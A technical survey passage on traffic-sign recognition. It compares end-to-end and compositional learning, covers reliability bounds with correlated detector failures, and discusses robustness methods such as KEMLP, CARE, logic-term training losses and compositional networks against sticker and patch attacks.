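Each extra step also adds a chance of error. Wies's team proved that the error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for steps with random outcomes: if the learner's error on a single step is at most *e/M*, its total error over *M* steps is at most *e*. To guarantee a total error of at most 1% over ten steps, the average error per step must be at most 0.1%.

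### When the whole is easier than its parts

Learning the components can also take more data. Joshi's team constructed a function with two steps. For each of *D* particular inputs, the first step outputs 0 or 1, and a learner can find out which only from an example. The second step always outputs 0. An end-to-end learner therefore needs no examples, but a learner with fewer than *D*/2 examples of the first step may still get a quarter of that step's outputs wrong. In a milder case, a car that only has to decide whether to stop at a traffic sign doesn't need to tell a 30 limit from an 80, so images used to teach it the difference don't help with that decision.

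Most proofs that end-to-end learning is hard also concern the worst case. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that they typically show some function in a class is hard to learn, which leaves open how hard a particular function is. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a model can learn some multi-step problems from final answers alone if partly correct reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. The number of training rounds then grows at most with the square of the number of steps. Without that property, it may grow exponentially.

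Sign recognition seems to be one of the easier problems. A network that has only learned to detect red octagons already labels most stop signs correctly, so it gets useful feedback long before it can read the text. This may partly explain why end-to-end networks could exceed 99% on the German benchmark without any labels for shape or text. The theory therefore gives little reason to think end-to-end learning is infeasible for common signs. The theory is more relevant to signs with few examples.

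### From strings of symbols to signs

The results on supervised steps depend on using the same function at every step, so that a chain of *T* steps provides *T* examples of one function. If every step has its own function, the number of examples needed grows linearly with *T* again, as Joshi's team points out. The detectors for shape, colour and text are different functions, and each needs its own training. With only three detectors, the difference between linear and constant growth would be small anyway. Reading a word fits the theory better because one letter recogniser can serve every position, so a picture of the word STOP with each letter labelled gives it four examples.

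The theory also requires a finite set of symbols. Joshi's team found that when the intermediate results can be any real number, a class of functions can be simple for one step but have infinite complexity after two. Components that a person can name, such as "octagon" and "red", meet this requirement because they form a small finite set, unlike the continuous values inside an end-to-end network.

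Component labels for signs also differ from the intermediate symbols in the sequence problems, because they often add no information to the sign's own label. In the sequence problems, the intermediate symbols provide information that the final answer does not. On a clean American sign, the label "stop sign" already implies an octagon, the colour red and the word STOP, so a program could fill in the component labels from the manual. Any reduction in the data needed then comes from the knowledge in the manual and from using each detector on many signs. Component labels are more informative on damaged signs, because a person has to look at the picture to see which components are still visible.

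### Testing the detectors separately

A developer also needs data to show that a finished system is safe enough. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance systems, argue that a system built from meaningful parts can need exponentially fewer examples. Wies's team later noted that the paper's proof concerns validation, although its title mentions training.

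Directly testing whether the whole system's failure rate is below *e* takes on the order of 1/*e* examples. For instance, confirming that it misreads no more than one sign in a million takes about three million signs.

Now suppose the system fails only when *T* components fail together, and let *zₜ* be the event that component *t* fails. The probability of a system failure is

*P(z₁) · P(z₂ | z₁) · ... · P(z_T | z₁, ..., z_{T−1})*.

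Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the components *c*-approximately independent if the failure of earlier components multiplies the probability that the next one fails by at most *c*. The probability of a system failure is then at most

*cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · ... · P(z_T)*.

Each component's failure rate is much larger than the product of the rates, so it takes far fewer examples to measure. If none of the components fails on *m* random examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* all their failure rates are below 4 ln(*T/δ*)/*m*. For three components and 95% confidence, ln(3/0.05) is about 4.09, so about 16,400 examples without a failure bound each rate at 0.001. The same images can serve for all three components. With *c* = 1, the bound for the system is 0.001³, or one failure in a billion. Establishing that bound by testing the whole system directly would take about three billion examples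 without a failure. An exact calculation for the case of no failures gives the same component bounds from only about 4,100 examples.

The bound leaves out failures that happen while every component works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put these failures, such as a burst tyre, in a separate term that they assume is close to zero. For a sign reader, this term includes every mistake in the rule. The Surrey team's rule misses a Mexican stop sign even if the OCR software reads ALTO perfectly, and no test of the individual detectors would reveal this mistake.

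The derivation also doesn't require the components to detect different things. Three end-to-end classifiers that each recognise the whole sign would get the same bound if their errors were independent. The argument supports using detectors for shape, colour and text only if they fail for more varied reasons than three such classifiers would.

### Glare and other common causes

Suppose that each detector fails on 0.1% of images, and that low sun dazzles the camera and disables all three in one image in 10,000. The system's failure rate is then close to 10⁻⁴, about 100,000 times the bound of 10⁻⁹ that applies when *c* is 1. The theorem still holds, but *c* is now about 1,000. Once two detectors have failed, glare is almost certainly the cause, so the third detector's probability of failing rises from 0.001 to nearly 1. The bound becomes roughly 1,000³ × 10⁻⁹ = 1, which is useless. The test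 may also miss the problem, because a random sample of 16,400 images has about one chance in five of containing no such glare, and a sample of 4,100 has about two chances in three.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derived a simple formula for two subsystems that each fail at a low rate *p*. If *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, both fail together at a rate of about

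*ρp + p²*.

The glare example corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. In experiments, pairs of small convolutional networks trained on handwritten letters or on photographs of animals and vehicles had error correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Giving the two networks different designs or different starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate images helped a little, reducing the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters. The errors coincided almost completely on the images about which the networks were most confident. Training networks to make uncorrelated errors was possible, but it made them less accurate.

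Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how much labelled test data it would take to show that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers in Germany. The table gives their most favourable estimates, for a car ten times safer than the average driver.

| Perception system | Labelled video frames needed |
|---|---|
| One system, tested as a whole | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 52 million |
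| Three independent subsystems | 1.5 million |
| Two subsystems with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three subsystems with correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01 therefore removes most of the saving, and the measured values were more than fifty times higher. Showing that the correlation is low enough again takes on the order of 1/*e* examples, where *e* is the failure rate allowed for the whole system. Developers have to argue for independence from what they know about causes instead, for example that glare cannot affect a stored map of stop signs.

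These correlations come from networks that did the same task, so they may overstate the correlation between a shape detector and a text reader. Gottschalk's team found that giving networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions reduced the correlation more efficiently, though it did not bring the full saving. The correlation between the errors of shape, colour and text detectors on real roads matters for any system that combines them. One such system is KEMLP, which uses rules about shape and content to correct a sign classifier. Its theoretical analysis also assumes a form of independence.

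### Any one component, or all of them

The product bound applies only when components are redundant, meaning that any one of them is enough to identify the sign. Many rules instead require all the components, so a single failed detector is enough to miss the sign. The table shows the results for three detectors with independent errors, each of which misses 1% of stop signs and raises a false alarm on 1% of other signs.

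| Rule for reporting a stop sign | Missed stop signs (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detector responds | 0.0001 | 2.97 |
| At least two respond | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| All three respond | 2.97 | 0.0001 |

Requiring all three detectors to agree makes false alarms very rare, but the overall miss rate is nearly the sum of the individual miss rates. Requiring only one has the opposite effect. A designer has to decide which error is worse, since a missed stop sign can cause a collision at a junction and a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Gottschalk's team recommends choosing the required number of detectors to balance the two.

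Metagol's rule for stop signs is strict because it requires two conditions, both of which depend on the OCR software. Aleph's starting rule, which has all five conditions, would be even stricter.

A component also adds redundancy only if it can identify the sign by itself. In the United States, an octagon or the word STOP is normally enough to identify a stop sign, but the colour red is not, and a car that relied on it would stop for every red sign. A stop sign therefore has two redundant components. If each has a failure rate of 0.001 and their errors are independent, the bound is one in a million, a thousand times weaker than with three components. Only the digits show the value of a speed limit, so the bound for that value is the error rate of the digit reader.

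## How can rules about shape and content correct a neural network?

The Surrey team's sign reader relies on its rules alone, so it can miss a stop sign if it badly misreads one word. A less drastic design keeps an end-to-end network as the main classifier and uses rules about shape and content to correct its mistakes. Developers can apply the rules while the network is training or when the system makes a prediction. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduces KEMLP, a system that applies the rules at prediction time, and tests it on German traffic signs.

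### Sufficient and necessary components

KEMLP adds detectors for particular borders and contents to a main model, a convolutional network that classifies the whole sign. A permissive rule infers the sign from a component, such as "if the digits are 20, the sign is a 20 speed limit". A preventative rule infers a component from the sign, such as "if the sign is a 20 speed limit, it has a round red border". The digits are sufficient to identify the sign, while the border is necessary but not sufficient, because other speed limits have it too.

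Gürel and colleagues wrote one rule of each kind for each of 12 sign classes. Six of these classes, including the stop sign, have a border that no other class shares, so both of their rules use the border. KEMLP therefore recognises a stop sign by its octagon and has no detector for the word STOP, whereas the Surrey rule used only the word.

A factor graph combines the outputs. This is a network of variables joined by factors, which are functions that score how well the joined variables fit together. For a single class, let *o* be the final answer (1 for "stop sign", 0 for "not a stop sign") and *s₀* the main model's output. Let *sᵢ* be the output of a permissive detector and *sⱼ* that of a preventative one. The probability of each answer is

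*P(o | s) = (1/Z) · exp( b(o) + w₀·1[o = s₀] + Σᵢ wᵢ·1[sᵢ ⇒ o] + Σⱼ wⱼ·1[o ⇒ sⱼ] )*.

Each bracket 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The *w*s are weights, *b(o)* allows for one answer being more common than the other, and *Z* makes the two probabilities add up to 1.

An implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. A permissive rule therefore changes the answer only when its detector responds, and a preventative rule only when its detector does not. This is easier to see in the log-odds, the logarithm of *P(o = 1)/P(o = 0)*, which work out as

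*b + w₀(2s₀ − 1) + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)*,

where *b* is *b(1) − b(0)*.

Suppose *b* is 0, the main model has a weight of 1, and the two octagon rules have weights of 2.2. If stickers make the main model miss a stop sign, the model contributes −1. The octagon detectors still respond, so the permissive rule contributes +2.2 and the preventative rule contributes nothing. The total of 1.2 gives a probability of about 77% that the sign is a stop sign, so KEMLP corrects the mistake. If the main model instead mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign, it contributes +1, but the preventative rule contributes −2.2 because there is no octagon, and the probability falls to 23%.

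### Learning the weights

KEMLP learns its weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the correct answers in the training data as probable as possible. If a detector's reliability is the same with and without an attack, its best weight is

*w = ln[ a(1 − e) / (e(1 − a)) ]*.

A permissive detector's true rate, *a*, is the share of stop signs on which it responds, and its false rate, *e*, is the share of other signs on which it responds. For a preventative detector, *a* is the share of other signs that it correctly rules out, and *e* is the share of stop signs that it wrongly rules out. With *a* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.3, the weight is about 2.2, as in the example. A fairly poor detector can therefore overrule a main model whose weight is low.

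On clean training data the main model is almost always right, so ordinary training would give it nearly all the weight and leave the rules with no effect. To prevent this, Gürel's team randomly changed the main model's output in a chosen share of the training examples, imitating successful attacks. The share represents how often the designer expects an attack. The team tried several values and reported the best results, which used 40% for the sticker test, 80% for white-box attacks on pixels and 20% for bad weather and lighting. A car has to use one setting for all conditions, but with a fixed share of 50% the team still found consistent improvements across 46 kinds of attack and damage.

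Before the detectors run, a 2004 algorithm called GrabCut separates the sign from its background. For the border detectors, the software then keeps only the pixels at the sign's edge and passes them to a small convolutional network. For contents such as arrows and digits, it traces the outlines inside the sign and passes those to other networks. The team also penalized the detectors' errors unequally during training, so that permissive detectors would rarely respond to the wrong sign, even if they missed some of the right ones, and preventative detectors would rarely miss the right sign.

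### Does accuracy rise with more detectors?

Gürel and colleagues proved a bound for a simple case in which the main model is always right on unaltered images and always wrong on attacked ones, and both kinds of image are equally common. Its best weight is then zero, and the detectors decide everything. If there are *n* permissive and *n* preventative detectors, all with the same rates and with independent errors, the published bound is

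*accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(a − e)²)*.

With *a* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.3, the exponent is −1.5 for *n* = 3 and −5 for *n* = 10.

| Rules of each kind | Detectors in total | Published bound (%) | Corrected bound (%) | Exact accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 77.7 | 52.8 | 89.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 99.3 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

The published bound needs correcting because its proof applies a standard inequality as if the answer depended on *n* detector outputs, when it depends on 2*n*. The exponent should be −*n*(*a* − *e*)². The last column gives the exact accuracy when tied votes are right half the time. With ten rules of each kind, it is 99.15%, slightly below the published bound of 99.33%. The main conclusion still holds, since accuracy approaches 100% exponentially as the number of detectors grows.

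KEMLP has only one rule of each kind per class, which is too few for this theory to guarantee much. A second theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP must be more accurate than its main model. For example, if a main model classifies every unaltered image correctly but only 5% of attacked ones, again in equal numbers, even perfect detectors fail to meet the condition with one rule of each kind. If the detectors have true and false rates of 0.8 and 0.3, meeting it takes 15 rules of each kind. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so KEMLP can still do better than its main model without meeting it, but only experiments can show whether it does.

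The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for this design. Both rules for the stop sign depend on the same border pixels, and nearly every detector depends on GrabCut, so a bad cut-out can cause several detectors to fail at once.

### Stickers and altered pixels

The experiments used 14,880 training images and 3,888 test images from GTSRB, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The team chose 12 of the 43 classes because they were common and looked different from one another, and said that covering all 43 would take a lot of engineering work. This choice probably made the task easier for the rules, because only three of the 12 classes are speed limits and half have a border that none of the others share.

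For the sticker test, Gürel's team digitally pasted the original stickers onto Eykholt and colleagues' 40 stop sign images. The main model's accuracy on these images was 5%, and KEMLP raised it to 87.5%. Both systems classified all 40 unaltered signs correctly.

The main model recognised 2 of the 40 attacked signs, and KEMLP recognised 35. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the test is too small to compare good systems with each other. A single network trained on signs with computed patches pasted on recognised 36 of the attacked signs without any rules, though only 38 of the 40 unaltered ones. Adding KEMLP's rules to that network brought both scores to 40. Even a perfect score on 40 signs is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. The stickers also leave the octagon's edge mostly intact, so the test suits a system that identifies stop signs by their borders.

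The pixel attacks used the full test set. In these attacks, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to a set amount on a scale from 0 to 255. The table also includes a network trained on attacked images, the standard defence, known as adversarial training. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | No attack | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 | Size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.4 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
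| Ordinary network with KEMLP | 98.3 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 48.9 | 26.1 |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.7 | 84.2 | 71.8 | 43.2 | 13.0 |
| Adversarially trained network with KEMLP | 96.8 | 92.1 | 81.6 | 59.2 | 30.6 |

At size 8, the rules raised the ordinary network's accuracy to that of the adversarially trained one, and they lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.7 for adversarial training. For the adversarially trained network, the rules improved clean accuracy as well. They also helped against attacks that neither network was trained on. For example, they raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 27.0% to 63.4% against the stronger setting of computed distortions that resemble JPEG compression.

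Fog reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 76.2%, and the rules raised it only to 78.1%, perhaps because fog blurs both the border and the contents. The rules helped more with poor contrast, raising accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4%. For a car, fog is arguably a more important test than attacks optimised to cause errors, because it is much more common.

The KEMLP results concern only robustness and do not show that rules reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Gürel's team trained the main model on the full set of images and then trained 18 more networks as detectors.

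### The detectors were not the target

The white-box attacks in the table, which use knowledge of a network's internals, targeted only the main model. For the adversarially trained network, that is the whole classifier, but for KEMLP it is one of 19 networks. The two scores of 71.8% at size 8 are therefore not directly comparable, and KEMLP's would probably be lower if the attack also targeted its detectors.

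Gürel and colleagues could not run the usual attack on the complete system because it requires tracing small pixel changes through every step of the calculation, which is impossible with GrabCut. They instead used a black-box attack, which relies only on the system's outputs. They trained an ordinary convolutional network to copy KEMLP's answers, computed an attack on the copy, and tested the altered images on KEMLP. At size 8, KEMLP reached 76.2% on these images and its main model 60.5%.

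This attack does target the whole system, but it is weak. KEMLP scored higher under it than when the attacker targeted only the main model with full knowledge of it. The copy had the same architecture as the main model and no separate border detector, so the attack may have exploited weaknesses that KEMLP's detectors do not share. The rules also did not always help. At size 32, they reduced the accuracy of the two networks with the strongest adversarial training by 1.7 and 0.9 points.

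A more direct test would put stickers across the octagon's corners, or optimise the stickers against the border detectors. Attackers have defeated earlier defences with a step like GrabCut by replacing that step with a smooth approximation when computing the attack.

### Certificates for signs, animals and words

A test can only show that particular attacks fail, whereas a certificate is a proof that no change below a given size can alter the answer. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for certificates for systems of detectors and rules the year before KEMLP. They split the proof into two steps. The first uses existing methods for single networks to bound how far a small change to the input can shift each detector's output. The second bounds how far those shifts can move the probability of the final answer.

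The second step can be very slow. Yang and colleagues proved that, for general sets of weighted rules, checking a certificate is at least as hard as adding up the scores of every possible combination of true and false statements. The number of combinations doubles with each new statement. They found efficient methods for cases where a program for computing that sum is available. Their analysis assumed an attacker with full knowledge of a chosen share of the detectors. They did not test traffic signs, but on pictures of primates, with rules about which species belong to which family, they certified more than 50% of answers with half the detectors under attack.

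Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, returned to KEMLP's 12 classes of sign with a method that scales better. CARE has 20 detectors for signs and 58 rules, and approximates the slow sum with a graph convolutional network, which passes information between statements that share a rule. Its certificates come from randomised smoothing. The system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability *p₁* and the runner-up *p₂*, no change smaller than

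*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))*

can alter the result. Here *σ* is the amount of noise and *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With *σ* = 0.25, *p₁* = 0.95 and *p₂* = 0.05, *R* is about 0.41.

Zhang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of images whose answer is correct and provably stays the same. In the table, "component labels only" refers to a single network that also learned to predict the components but had no rules.

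| Task | Size of change | Best system without rules (%) | Component labels only (%) | CARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.4 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| Animals | 2.0 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 61.8 |
| Five-letter words | 0.5 | 24.8 | 11.8 | 73.6 |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 53.8 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

The gain is 1.1 points for signs, or about five of the 486 images, and very large for animals and words. For PDF files, the paper's main comparison is with a system that scored 22.6%, but most of the gain disappears when the comparison is with a network that learned the component labels without rules. On the other three tasks, learning component labels without rules did not perform as well as CARE.

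The number of redundant components probably explains much of this pattern. Each animal has many listed attributes, such as fur, flippers or spots, so several detectors can fail without making the animal ambiguous. Any three letters of a word, in their correct positions, are enough to identify it among the 50 words. Each sign in CARE has just one attribute that identifies it, and if the detector for that attribute fails, the remaining attributes can only rule out other signs. A further test on animals supports this explanation. Under the heaviest noise, certified accuracy for changes of size 2.0 was 22.8% without rules, 29.2% with 10 randomly chosen attribute detectors, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. Averaging 30 networks that all classify the whole animal, instead of 3, added only one or two points.

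CARE's small gain on signs is still surprising given KEMLP's large ones. One possible reason is that CARE uses the same kind of convolutional network for every sign detector, whereas KEMLP first isolates borders and outlines. CARE's detectors may therefore fail together on more images. The systems without rules were also stronger in CARE's comparison because they had all trained on noisy images.

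The certificates also cover only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.4 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image alters each value by less than 1%. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.7, so a certificate of size 0.4 does not apply to a sticker.

### Attacking all the detectors at once

On the word task, Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack that KEMLP's tests lacked. When the attacker targeted only the main model, CARE read 80.4% of the words correctly. When the attacker targeted the main model and all five letter detectors together, with changes of the same size, CARE's accuracy fell to 47.4% to 52.6%, depending on how the team had trained the main model. The main models alone scored 12.0% to 34.0% on the same images.

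The rules therefore kept a clear but smaller advantage. Attacking only one component of a redundant system can make the system look much safer than it is, and KEMLP's white-box results have this weakness. The word task is also a favourable case, since recognition of two letters can fail without making the word ambiguous. For a stop sign, KEMLP has only the octagon as evidence against a wrong prediction by the main model.

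This joint attack was not the strongest possible, because it was designed to make the word and letter predictions wrong on average, without steering them towards a particular word. A stronger attack would push the word prediction towards another word on the list and each letter detector towards the matching letter. The wrong answers would then satisfy all the rules, so the rules could not correct them. For a sign, the equivalent is a sticker pattern that makes the main model predict a speed limit and the border detector predict a circle. This is harder than fooling one network, especially with physical stickers.

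### Putting the rules into the training

KEMLP has to run 19 networks for every sign. Building the rules into the training leaves only one network to run on the road. The Surrey group tried this in 2024, as Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe. Their convolutional network looks at an image once and makes three predictions: the class of the sign, its shape and its colour. The ILP system Aleph supplies one rule for each of 11 classes, for instance

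```
traffic_sign(A, no_passing_sign) :-
    has_shape(A, circle),
    has_colour(A, red).
```

A constraint matrix stores one rule per row, with three columns for the numbers that identify the rule's class, shape and colour. With 11 rules, the matrix is 11 × 3. An earlier method needed one column for every possible value, so 11 classes, 5 shapes and 4 colours would have required an 11 × 20 matrix.

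For each image, the training software looks up the probabilities that the network gives to the three entries in a row. It then needs a way to say how far the network's output satisfies "no-passing sign and circle and red" when each part is only probable. Functions that extend the logical "and" to values between 0 and 1 are called t-norms. Chaghazardi and colleagues tried two of them. If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to the circle, 0.8 to the no-passing sign and 0.9 to red, the results are:

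- **Product t-norm:** 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50
- **Gödel t-norm:** min(0.7, 0.8, 0.9) = 0.7

The software repeats this for all 11 rules and keeps the highest value, *G*. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

*L = L(class) + L(shape) + L(colour) + (1 − G)*.

The first three terms are the usual cross-entropy losses, each equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In the example, if the no-passing rule has the highest value, the logic term adds 0.50 with the product t-norm and 0.3 with the Gödel t-norm. During training, the network can increase the product value by raising any of the three probabilities, but it can increase the Gödel value only by raising the lowest one, here the circle's.

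### Consistent but wrong

The logic term contains no information about which sign is in the picture, so it rewards any combination that satisfies a rule, even if that combination is wrong for the image. Suppose the image shows a stop sign, whose rule requires a red octagon. The table compares two possible outputs of the network, using the Gödel t-norm.

| | Right but unsure | Wrong but consistent |
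|---|---|---|
| Stop sign / no-passing sign | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| Octagon / circle | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| Red | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logic term | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy terms | 1.02 | 4.61 |
| Total loss | 1.42 | 4.71 |

The logic term favours the wrong answer. This does little harm during training, because the cross-entropy terms are much larger and depend on the correct labels. But those labels already satisfy the rules, so a network that learns them perfectly does too, even without the logic term. Any benefit from the logic term must come from how it changes the course of training.

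On the road, the Surrey network has no labels and no longer uses the loss, so nothing prevents it from predicting both a speed-limit sign and an eight-sided shape. KEMLP would at least compare the two predictions. A white-box attacker can also treat the Surrey network as an ordinary network, because it has no GrabCut step to obstruct the attack.

The team trained on 150 images from each class, 1,650 in all, and tested on 50 more from each. They also used five existing sets of attacked signs, including two made with the RP2 sticker method. On average over ten training runs, the logic term with the Gödel t-norm made the network slightly more accurate on unaltered stop signs and considerably more accurate on attacked ones. With the product t-norm, accuracy on the attacked signs was between that of the Gödel version and the baseline. The team also tested other classes on one of the attack sets,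 and accuracy improved for most of them. The paper presents these accuracies only as charts.

The baseline is the same network with the same shape and colour labels but no logic term, so the improvement doesn't come from extra labels alone. It might still come from the logic term's reward for confidence rather than from the rules. The team did not include a third version with a reward for confidence but no rules, which would separate the two explanations.

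They also didn't vary the number of training images. Both networks trained on the same 1,650 images, which are few compared with the full benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show how many images the rules can replace. As in the group's earlier work, nobody designed an attack against the new network.

### From single signs to driving video

The logic term doesn't depend on the correct label, so a developer can calculate *1 − G* for an unlabelled image, whereas the cross-entropy terms need a label. Driving video is a natural place to try this, because labelling every object in every frame is slow and expensive. Each object also needs several labels, such as what it is, what it is doing and where it is, so there are more possible contradictions than with a single sign.

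ROAD-R is a dataset of driving video whose labels come with a list of logical requirements, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a method by Stoian and colleagues that applies t-norms to such requirements. Ordinary t-norm losses would have needed more than 100 GiB of memory, too much for most graphics processors. Stoian's team reduced this to below 25 GiB by storing the requirements as sparse matrices, which leave out the zeros.

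With labels for only 20% of the data, the Gödel t-norm improved mean average precision by up to 3.95%, according to Manas and colleagues. Mean average precision is a standard score for detectors that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Because the researchers deliberately limited the labels, this is more direct evidence about scarce labels than either KEMLP or the Surrey network provides. The gain is modest, though, and 3.95% is the best case. The result also doesn't show how many labels the requirements saved, which would depend on how much more labelled video a network without them needs to reach the same score.

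Like KEMLP, Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets by Manas and colleagues applies knowledge at prediction time, but to driving scenes. It gives a short list of possible labels for each object instead of one answer, and guarantees that the list contains the correct label at a rate the user chooses. It makes separate lists for the type of road user, its location and its action, then uses a graph of known relationships to remove labels that do not fit together. On two driving video datasets, this made the lists up to 80% shorter while keeping the guarantee. A car that receives a list containing both "stop sign" and "speed limit" can slow down, which is safer than acting on a single wrong label predicted with high confidence.

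## Can a network be built to recognise parts and concepts?

KEMLP uses a separately trained detector for each component and hand-written rules to combine them. A developer can also build components into a network's structure. A compositional network learns from class labels alone to find recurring visual parts, such as a wheel or a piece of red border, and where each part belongs in each kind of object. A concept bottleneck model predicts properties that people have named, such as "octagon", and uses those predictions to predict the class, so it needs labels for the properties too.

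### Parts in their expected places

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the final classification layers of an ordinary convolutional network. The remaining layers turn an image into a grid, where a list of numbers *fᵢ* at each position *i* describes what the image looks like around that point. Clustering these lists across the training images gives several hundred recurring patterns, which serve as the parts. A person can recognise some of them, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus.

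Let *μₖ* be the centre of cluster *k*, with *μₖ* and *fᵢ* both scaled to length 1. The model then assumes that part *k* produces the features *fᵢ* with probability density

*p(fᵢ | k) = exp(σ μₖᵀfᵢ) / Z*.

This is largest when *fᵢ* and *μₖ* point in the same direction. The constant *σ* sets how close the match must be, and *Z* makes the density add up to 1. Each class *y* also has a template of weights *α*, which give the probability of finding each part at each position. A template for cars seen from the side, for example, expects tyres near the bottom. The fit between the image and the class at position *i* is

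*p(fᵢ | y) = Σₖ α(i, k, y) · p(fᵢ | k)*,

and the fit for the whole image is the product over all positions. A bus looks different from the front and the side, so each class has four templates and the network uses the one that fits best.

### Switching off what does not fit

A sticker would ruin this product, because one very poor fit brings the whole product close to zero. Kortylewski's team therefore added an outlier model, which describes what the features look like where something else covers the object. It uses the same parts, but its weights do not depend on the position or the class, and it learns them from photographs that contain none of the target objects. At each position, the network uses whichever model explains the features better. If *q* is the assumed probability that something covers a position, the score for class *y* is

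*s(y) = Σᵢ max( log[(1 − q) · p(fᵢ | y)], log[q · p(fᵢ | outlier)] )*.

Suppose a stop sign fills nine positions, and an attacker covers one of them with a patch that looks like part of a yield sign. With made-up scores, and an outlier score of −5 at the patch, the result is:

| | Stop sign | Yield sign |
|---|---|---|
| Eight uncovered positions | 8 × (−1) = −8 | 8 × (−4) = −32 |
| Patch, class templates only | −30 | −1 |
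| Total without the outlier model | −38 | **−33** |
| Patch, with the outlier model | −5 | −1 |
| Total with the outlier model | **−13** | −33 |

Without the outlier model, the patch outweighs the rest of the sign and the network classifies the sign as "yield". The outlier model limits how much any one position can count against a class, so the other eight positions determine the class. The network also produces a map of the regions it ignored, which an engineer can inspect.

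The method worked well on partly hidden vehicles. Kortylewski and colleagues trained both networks only on clear views, then tested them on vehicles with other objects pasted over 60–80% of each one. ResNeXt, a standard convolutional network, got 55.9% right, and a compositional network built on ResNeXt got 83.3%. On real photographs with various amounts of occlusion, ResNeXt averaged 87.7% and the compositional network 93.5%. But when both networks also trained on vehicles with artificial patches and objects pasted over them, ResNeXt averaged 94.1% and the compositional network 95.0%. Pasting needs no new photographs or labels, so the compositional design saved little data collection or labelling.

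The robustness depends on the training loss as well as the arrangement of parts. Extra terms in the loss require the parts and templates to describe the features of real objects well, in addition to telling the classes apart. Without these terms, average accuracy on the artificially covered vehicles fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, close to the ordinary network's 83.4%.

### Patches on vehicles and signs

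An attacker chooses the place and pattern that do the most damage, so resistance to accidental occlusion might not carry over to attacks. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two black-box attacks. Texture PatchAttack takes patches from a library of textures and learns where to place them. Sparse-RS searches at random for a position and for the colour of each pixel. Both adjust the patch in response to the network's output, so the patches target the network under test, unlike the stickers in the Surrey experiment.

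On PASCAL3D+, a set of vehicle photographs, one texture patch covering up to 10% of the image fooled a standard network in 91.6% of cases. The attack succeeded in 34.2% of cases against an adversarially trained network and 7.8% against the compositional network, which had not been trained on any attacks. On unattacked images, the compositional network was 98.2% accurate and the standard network 98.8%. Splitting the same area into four patches raised the success rates to 95.4% for the standard network, 79.5% for the adversarially trained one and 24.9% for the compositional one. Adversarial training used a weaker attack with random patch positions, because Cosgrove's team considered training on the strong one impractical.

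Traffic signs were much harder. On 1,000 test images from GTSRB, the compositional network's clean accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for the standard network. It confused speed-limit signs with one another, which have the same shape and colours. Its attack success rate is misleading because it leaves out the images that the network already got wrong. The table therefore adds the share of all images that stay correct under attack, which is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. All figures in the table are percentages, and the patches cover up to 1% of the image.

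| Network | Clean accuracy | Texture attack succeeds | Still correct | Sparse-RS succeeds | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 90.1 | 9.4 | 92.6 | 7.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 95.5 | 79.9 | 19.2 | 79.4 | 19.7 |
| Compositional | 61.7 | 23.7 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 34.6 |
| Compositional, fine-tuned parts | 75.9 | 40.6 | 45.1 | 64.2 | 27.2 |
| The same, plus a standard network (cautious setting) | 85.1 | 36.4 | 54.1 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
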